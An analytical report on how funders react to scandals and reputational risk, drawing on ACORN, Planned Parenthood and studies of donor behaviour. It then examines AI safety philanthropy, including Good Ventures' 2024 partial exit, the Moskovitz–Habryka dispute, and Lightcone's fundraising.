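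The clearest case of exits causing further exits was among ACORN's own state chapters, at least half of which disbanded in the six months after the videos. Every chapter that left took members and local money with it, which made staying less attractive for the others. Even a chapter that still trusted Bertha Lewis and the national staff had good reason to leave before the national body failed. But the chapters were also reacting to the videos and to ACORN's damaged name, so earlier exits were only part of the cause.

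Most of the private funders that left ACORN were probably responding to a common shock, and some of those that left in autumn 2009 were responding to official pressure. One foundation may have persuaded another to leave, but ACORN's history can be explained without assuming that.

An exit can even attract other funders. When Komen withdrew in 2012, the backlash brought Planned Parenthood donations, including some from a foundation and another cancer charity. In the cascade model, an exit discourages other funders only if they take it as evidence about the grantee. Planned Parenthood's supporters blamed Komen's exit on political pressure, so they took it as evidence about Komen and had no reason to doubt Planned Parenthood.

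### How donors react to charity scandals

Researchers have studied how news of a scandal affects a charity's donations. Such news is a common shock, meaning that it can affect many donors at once. One study used data on wrongdoing by top managers of nonprofits between 1995 and 2002. After a news report of embezzlement, annual donations fell by 42.4 percent, and the charities spent an average of 4.80 cents more to raise each dollar. Newspapers probably report the worst cases, so the typical theft may do less harm.

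American nonprofits must report significant thefts and other diversions of assets on their tax forms. A later study, *Spreading the News* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2024), compared these disclosures and media coverage with the donations that followed. Donations fell after a diversion, and fell further if the news media reported it. Larger losses and less transparent disclosures made the fall worse only when the media had covered the diversion. Donors were more forgiving of charities that recovered more of the money and improved their governance.

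ACORN had a mixed record by these standards. Its managers had hidden the theft and the press covered it widely, but ACORN had arranged to recover the money and begun to improve its controls. Based on the study's results, ACORN would probably have lost more support if it had recovered nothing, and Needmor's return is consistent with that.

Something other than openness may have softened donors' reactions in these records. A charity that describes a theft frankly on its tax form may also be better run, and many donors never read the form. Willems and Faulk tested openness on its own in three online experiments with 298, 214 and 2,371 American adults, reported in their 2019 paper *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?* Participants imagined having given $100 the year before to EarthLove, a fictitious charity, and said how much they would give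 this year. Some read that one employee had used the charity's resources for personal benefit, and others that three board members had committed fraud. The researchers also varied whether participants read that the charity had disclosed the fraud, that a newspaper had reported it, or both.

In the largest experiment, people who read nothing about fraud offered an average of $101.50. The table shows the averages for everyone else.

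| How the fraud came out | Misuse by one employee | Fraud by three board members |
|---|---|---|
| No information | $74.28 | $58.88 |
| The charity disclosed it | $77.98 | $64.21 |
| A newspaper reported it | $75.72 | $54.82 |
| Both | $73.35 | $55.42 |

When participants were not told how the misconduct came to light, the employee's misuse cut the average gift by 27 percent and the board members' fraud cut it by 42 percent. Voluntary disclosure made little or no difference. The strongest evidence for a benefit is that, after the more serious fraud, the average gift was $9 higher when the charity disclosed the fraud than when a newspaper did. Willems and Faulk did not trust this result because the four groups did not differ significantly overall. The experiment could have missed a small benefit. The gifts were also imaginary, and people may treat a charity they have supported for years differently.

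A charity's actions after a fraud may matter more than who announces it. Daniels (2019) describes an experiment by John Lauck, an accounting professor at Louisiana Tech University. Participants imagined that they had given $250 to a charity whose chief financial officer was later caught stealing. In different versions, the charity prosecuted the thief, fired the chief executive, apologized or reorganized its board. The reorganization required board members with financial expertise, excluded employees from the board and required regular reviews of the charity's finances. Participants were more willing to keep giving if the board addressed the fraud, but prosecution was not necessarily the best way to retain donors.

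ACORN did roughly the opposite after the videos, firing employees within days while the changes to its management took much longer.

Charities may face higher standards than companies. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2022) describes a double standard in which the public penalizes nonprofits more harshly than companies for the same offense. *Nonprofit scandals* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review, covers apologies, governance, trust and donations.

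### Does a scandal at one charity hurt others?

Xu (2022), in *Spillovers in the Charitable Market*, found that a large negative shock to one charity's reputation increased donations to charities with similar aims. This suggests that donors still cared about the mission and looked for another charity to carry it out, rather than losing faith in the whole field. Xu identified these shocks from the tone of media coverage and matched similar charities by the wording of their mission statements. Xu did not find the effect when matching charities by standard sector categories instead.

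In earlier scandals in the Netherlands, too, bad publicity about one charity usually did not hurt others, according to *What Oxfam cancellations tell us about donor motivation* (2018), a commentary on that year's Oxfam scandal.

However, a Give.org study of sexual harassment in charities found that donors' anger affected the charity, its cause and the wider sector, one of its authors told the Chronicle of Philanthropy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Xu's finding, because Give.org surveyed people about their attitudes and Xu measured donations. People may say they have lost trust in charities and still give to a rival.

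ACORN's successor groups seem to fit Xu's pattern, since foundations in California soon backed the new group there. But it employed many of the same people as ACORN, and some of its funders had never left.

### Do foundations behave like other donors?

These studies are about donors in general, and most of them measure total donations or ask the public about hypothetical gifts. There seems to be little or no direct research on whether one foundation's exit makes another leave. The 42.4 percent figure, for example, can't be applied to Ford or Mott.

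Contagion could be weaker or stronger among foundations than among the public. Foundation staff can read a grantee's accounts, visit its offices and question its managers, as CCHD's accountants did. In the model above, funders whose checks are right 90 percent of the time abandon a sound grantee only about 1 percent of the time. Foundations lose this protection if they don't check. If they all rely on the same newspaper story, and such stories are right 70 percent of the time, they will abandon a sound grantee together 30 percent of the time without copying anyone.

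A foundation provides a much larger share of a grantee's income than an ordinary donor does, so its exit can leave the grantee close to failure and give other funders a reason to leave. Personal ties may slow this down. *Volunteer Responses to Scandals in Nonprofit Organizations* (Jedicke, Nolte and Lindenmeier) surveyed 415 German volunteers about fictional cases in which a board had mismanaged money. Their willingness to donate fell more than their willingness to volunteer, which the paper attributes to volunteers' social ties and sense of identity. Needmor may have had similar ties with the ACORN affiliates it funded, though a survey of volunteers is only indirect evidence about a foundation.

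Foundations and ordinary donors also differ in what happens if they do nothing. About 7,000 British donors canceled their gifts to Oxfam in the early days of the 2018 scandal, which cost it 3.5 percent of its British income. In the Netherlands, 1,700 canceled, or 0.5 percent of Dutch donors. According to the Oxfam commentary, most donors stayed because staying required no action. A foundation's grant usually ends on a fixed date, and a staff member has to propose a new one and defend it to the trustees. A foundation that can't decide what to do during a scandal will therefore stop funding the grantee, even if nobody there has concluded that it should.

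## How do funders of AI safety organizations deal with reputational cost?

AI safety organizations do research and advocacy meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Most of their money comes from a few very rich people, who have no donors or customers to lose and could ignore bad publicity. The largest of these funders still stopped funding several areas in 2024. It said its leaders had too little time and energy for them, while one grantee who lost funding said the funder was protecting its reputation.

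### Who pays for AI safety?

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's staff research and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them.

The table gives rough estimates for the main funders, based mostly on public grant lists and the funders' own statements. The 2026 figures are projections.

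| Funder | Where the money comes from | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Several wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds | $30 million | $100 million |
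| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 total in the table. Its true share may be higher, because the $400 million covers only grants it has published. Under the 2026 projections, its share would fall to 57 percent, although its giving would more than double. But Longview's projection assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, and the OpenAI Foundation's money also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity.

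Twelve people evaluated applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round, but they were all advising one funder, Tallinn, so the fund is less varied than it looks (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*). For 2026, SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million, about 30 percent of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement (*SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*).

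More money may come from employees of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI when they sell their shares. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expects these new donors to be very busy and to have expertise in other fields. He thinks by default they will put much of their money into "legible, safe choices" or into cautious intermediaries that "make correlated mistakes". Such donors could easily avoid a controversial group without deciding that its work was bad.

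Experienced evaluators are short of time too. Mowshowitz has helped allocate SFF's money four times. In 2026 he and his colleagues were each supposed to spend 30 hours on more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. He says he always spends more than that, sometimes several times more. But evaluators who can't check a grantee properly have to rely on its reputation.

### What did Good Ventures leave?

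In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" (narrower fields within the areas it funded), which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one area. By default it would also stop expanding into new causes in the near term. It wrote that rapid growth had stretched it too thin because each new cause took so much of its leaders' time and energy. It had already told the affected grantees, and it said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

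The percentages make the exit sound smaller than it was for the people who depended on the money. Coefficient Giving gave around $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Five percent of that would be about $50 million, more than SFF gave to AI safety that year.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said it would not enter research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Other people in the field reported that Good Ventures was also leaving work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit, also lost its funding. It runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, and Lighthaven, a conference campus.

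Good Ventures wrote that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger said the same and apologized to the grantees for the surprise. He said that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes, and he invited other donors to get in touch. When Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that Open Philanthropy's staff could no longer recommend many of the grants they thought most valuable, Berger agreed that the effect was "non-trivial" but said that whether it was "huge" was a judgment call.

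### What did Moskovitz say about it?

Moskovitz answered questions at length in the online discussion that followed. According to Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton's *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode on the dispute, he has since deleted his account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, alongside other anonymous comments. Many of his can still be identified because the replies address him by name or because he writes about his and Tuna's grants.

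One of Moskovitz's early comments seemed to accept Habryka's suggestion that public reputation was a key consideration. He withdrew it, saying that readers had misunderstood him and that he had been responding to Habryka's mention of "weird" work that might have other downsides. The comment is therefore poor evidence that reputation was his main reason.

He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a term for the problem. Energy, attention, stress and political influence were all "more finite than capital", he wrote. For example, he was anxious about retribution for the couple's national political work, but he believed in the work enough to accept that. Funding insect welfare would also compete for attention with work on chickens, cows and pigs. He had thought about insects for a long time and was still not convinced, so he wanted somebody who felt strongly about them to take over.

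Habryka and others suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent organization and let it choose the grants. If a grant went wrong, Good Ventures could say that somebody else had made the decision. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, and his team told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer. He wrote that the world holds a funder responsible for every grant that results from its decisions.

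Moskovitz's example came from San Francisco, where many people blamed him and Tuna for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz said he had not even voted for Boudin. Their only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported him. They published a statement explaining this, but it helped only a little. The publisher LifeWay similarly held Komen responsible for an indirect connection when it withdrew its pink Bible because of Komen's grants.

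Moskovitz also described a moral objection. He did not want to find out again that he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". An outsider can't easily tell whether a funder who refuses to pay for such a speaker is protecting his reputation or thinks that paying is wrong.

One participant pointed out that most of the past year's bad press had concerned areas that Good Ventures was still funding. The cuts were therefore a poor way to avoid bad press, which suggests that Moskovitz had other reasons too. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention, but said he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations, so publicity was at least part of his thinking.

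### Habryka's account

Habryka thinks reputation played a much larger role. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he says that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He adds that a project had to be *obviously* safe, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

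Habryka had lost a major funder and thinks Open Philanthropy does more harm than good overall, so he is not a neutral source. The hosts call the episode one-sided. They invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it declined and sent a written reply, which they read at the end.

Readers of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* disagreed about whether Habryka had described Moskovitz fairly. One wrote that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the reputation story an oversimplification, and suggested that Moskovitz found it draining to be responsible for grants he had no time to examine. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad outline.

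Despite their disagreement, neither Habryka nor Moskovitz thinks that Good Ventures left because the work was too expensive for what it achieved. Habryka's claim about exceptions is also close to Moskovitz's own account. Moskovitz wrote that Good Ventures first tried to make precise cuts, but he could not predict from his first impression of a grant how it would turn out, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. He therefore chose broader exclusions.

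Habryka found the exact limits of these exclusions unclear. By his account, Open Philanthropy could not recommend a group to Good Ventures if even a small part of its work was building the "rationalist" community, the loose network of people around LessWrong. Federal agencies had similar trouble interpreting the ban on ACORN's "allied organizations", a term Congress had not defined.

Moskovitz accepted that his decisions seemed to have made Open Philanthropy's staff more cautious than he had intended, and he said he would try to lessen the effect. He and Habryka still disagreed about the value of the unusual projects to the field. Habryka thought the projects attracted talented people and other rich donors, and that cutting them would reduce support for everything else. Moskovitz suggested that Habryka could take the episode as evidence of how the projects looked to the people Habryka wanted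 to win over.

### What did Lightcone lose, and who replaced it?

Lightcone's relationship with Open Philanthropy had begun to weaken before the 2024 announcement. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,960,000 for Lightcone over two years, according to the funder's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*. Of this, $2,590,000 was for LessWrong and new projects, and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work, a final payment that gives a grantee time to adjust. Together the two grants were worth nearly $1.5 million a year, about half of the $3 million a year that Lightcone was spending by 2024.

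The announcement ended any chance of renewal, but Open Philanthropy might not have renewed the grants anyway. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of them, thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. He also said that when Good Ventures left, Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to continue the funding, and that he didn't know what it would have decided. Habryka's claim that Lightcone lost the money for reasons other than merit is therefore plausible but unproven.

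Private donors filled much of the gap. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each. Lightcone cut its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million, and in late 2024 it began asking its readers for money. At that point it had about $200,000 in the bank, less than a month of expected spending. In 2025 it raised enough to cover the $3.1 million it needed beyond its own earnings, which came mostly from renting out Lighthaven. Lighthaven took in $3.2 million that year and almost covered its costs.

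Habryka said that Lightcone would probably close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, its public appeal raised $1,457,155 toward a goal of $2 million, about $57,000 more than that minimum.

### How did FTX's collapse hurt other funders?

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been the best-known donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had briefly been a second very large funder alongside Good Ventures.

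Moskovitz had not run FTX's foundation or chosen its grants, but he said that its existence had not protected him from criticism. Outsiders judged the two donors by the movement they shared, and saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview". This differs from Xu's finding that a scandal at one charity increases donations to charities with similar aims. FTX was a funder rather than a charity, and its fall left the other big funder with more of the funding requests and more of the blame.

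Moskovitz had never thought that two large funders were enough, but he had taken FTX as a sign that more would come. After FTX collapsed, he "became quite fixated" on finding other donors. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had for years discouraged him from building grantmaking programs that could have attracted them. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it.

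Some of the damage was financial. FTX's bankruptcy estate sued to recover grants, and Lightcone gave back about half of what it had received from the Future Fund and spent another 15 percent on legal fees. Tallinn and a partner organization provided $1.7 million toward the settlement. In return, Tallinn, who had nothing to do with FTX's fraud, expected to pay only half of the grants that SFF's evaluators recommended for Lightcone until he had held back $1.29 million.

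### Good Ventures partly returns

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy and in research on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, because it was working with more donors who could pay for such projects.

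The return fits either explanation of the exit. Good Ventures' leaders may have found more time or become more convinced of the work's value, or these subjects may have become less embarrassing to fund. Right-of-center policy work had become more useful in any case, because Republicans had controlled both Congress and the presidency since January.

The announcement did not mention building the rationalist community, and two months later Habryka thought that Coefficient Giving still had some kind of blacklist that covered Lightcone. But in 2026 he started a platform on which several donors can fund projects together. Applications for its first round closed on August 23, with recommendations for about $20 million in grants planned for around October 23. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) tentatively listed Moskovitz as a funder, with about $5 million for the first round and $10 million over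 the first year if it went well. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that others gave at least as much, so Moskovitz's $5 million would be half of what Tallinn required.

This means Moskovitz was willing to work with one of his harshest critics. It is not a grant to Lightcone, although the platform charges a 3 percent fee, or $150,000 on $5 million.

The platform's rules deal with some of Moskovitz's earlier objections. Each funder keeps control of its own money and ranks the projects it wants to support, or evaluators whose choices it will follow. No funder can block another's grant. Moskovitz would be answerable only for the projects he chose if he picked them all himself, but following evaluators would again make him responsible for decisions he had not made.

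He would also help the other funders indirectly. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost, so each has more left for projects the other dislikes. Abortion opponents made the same argument against Komen when they said a grant for breast exams freed up money for abortions.

The platform may also make funders less likely to copy one another's mistakes. Funders in an informational cascade can see what others decided but not why. Habryka encourages evaluators on the platform to share their reasoning with one another and argue about it. But evaluators can also see one another's rankings by default, so a respected evaluator who leaves a group off the list may still influence the rest.

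### Has an attack cost any AI safety group its funders?

There seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a funder publicly leaving an AI safety organization because of hostile press, a subpoena or a politician's attack. Nor is there a clear case of an AI safety organization gaining funders because of an attack, as Planned Parenthood did in 2012.

This is weak evidence that funders would stand by a group under attack. A funder can let a grant expire without giving a reason, and a new donor can avoid a controversial group from the start. Neither decision leaves a public record. The Good Ventures exit is well documented only because Good Ventures announced it, Moskovitz answered questions, and a former grantee kept talking about it.

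Reputation also affects an organization's relationships with clients. In October 2025 Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party should change. The report's team hired Lightcone because it could work quickly, but asked it to state that the contract did not imply support for Lightcone's other activities or philosophical views.

FAR.AI, a Berkeley research group that studies how AI systems fail, is at the other extreme. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, enough that it plans to double its research staff from 15 to 30, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a fund backed by an association of AI companies. FAR.AI does not say how much each committed,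 so one of them could still be providing most of the money. FAR.AI and Lightcone both work on AI safety, but outsiders have much less to object to in FAR.AI's technical research than in Lightcone's forum and conference venue, which welcome unpopular opinions.

### How much do these groups resemble ACORN and Planned Parenthood?

AI safety organizations share some of the features that decided how ACORN and Planned Parenthood fared, though they differ greatly from one another.

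| Feature | ACORN | Planned Parenthood | AI safety organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of funders | Several foundations, a union, banks and governments | More than 656,000 individual donors, plus governments | One couple provides most of the known money |
| Type of money | Dues, private and public | Largely payments for treating patients | Mostly private fortunes |
| Supporters who can give | Low-income members | Many | Few, but some of them are very rich |
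| Reserves | Almost none | About five months' spending | Less than a month at Lightcone in late 2024 |
| Governance | Managers hid a theft from the board | No comparable scandal | Funders, evaluators and grantees often overlap |

AI safety organizations depend on fewer funders than ACORN did. ACORN failed after its funders left one after another, but many of these organizations could lose most of their income through a single decision by Good Ventures. The remaining funders would struggle to replace the money, since Coefficient Giving gave nearly three times as much in 2025 as the other funders in the table combined.

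Like the endowed foundations that left ACORN, Good Ventures has no public donations to lose. But Moskovitz was tired of being blamed for other people's choices, and some of his own supporters complained that Open Philanthropy dropped grantees too quickly while others complained that it was too slow. Criticism of an endowed funder falls on a few individuals, so its decisions can depend on how much they will tolerate.

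Government grants are a small part of AI safety funding, so Congress could do less direct damage to an AI safety group than it did to ACORN. A politician who wanted to hurt such a group would have more effect by pressuring its private funders, and Moskovitz was already worried about retribution.

Few AI safety groups have supporters who could replace a large funder. LessWrong has an unusually big audience, with 4.2 million users in 2025, and most research groups have nothing comparable. Even so, the $1.46 million in Lightcone's 2026 appeal works out to about 35 cents per user, and Planned Parenthood raised twice as much in three days. The new donors from Anthropic and OpenAI could help, though much of their wealth would come from companies that some AI safety groups criticize.

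Lightcone most resembles ACORN in how hard its connections are to untangle. Habryka runs Lightcone, which asks SFF for grants, and he helped build the software that SFF uses to allocate them. He has also been a manager of another grantmaker, the Long Term Future Fund, and he now operates a platform for funders and serves as one of its evaluators. Nothing public suggests that Lightcone's managers hid anything like ACORN's embezzlement.

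People in the field try to manage conflicts of interest. About half of SFF's evaluators have historically stepped aside when Lightcone applied, often because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone never applied to the Long Term Future Fund, because Habryka had a role there.

Such precautions would matter less to a hostile investigator looking for connections. When GAO traced federal money to ACORN, it treated a shared address as a possible link between organizations. Lighthaven hosted more than 35 programs and large events in a year, most run by outside groups.
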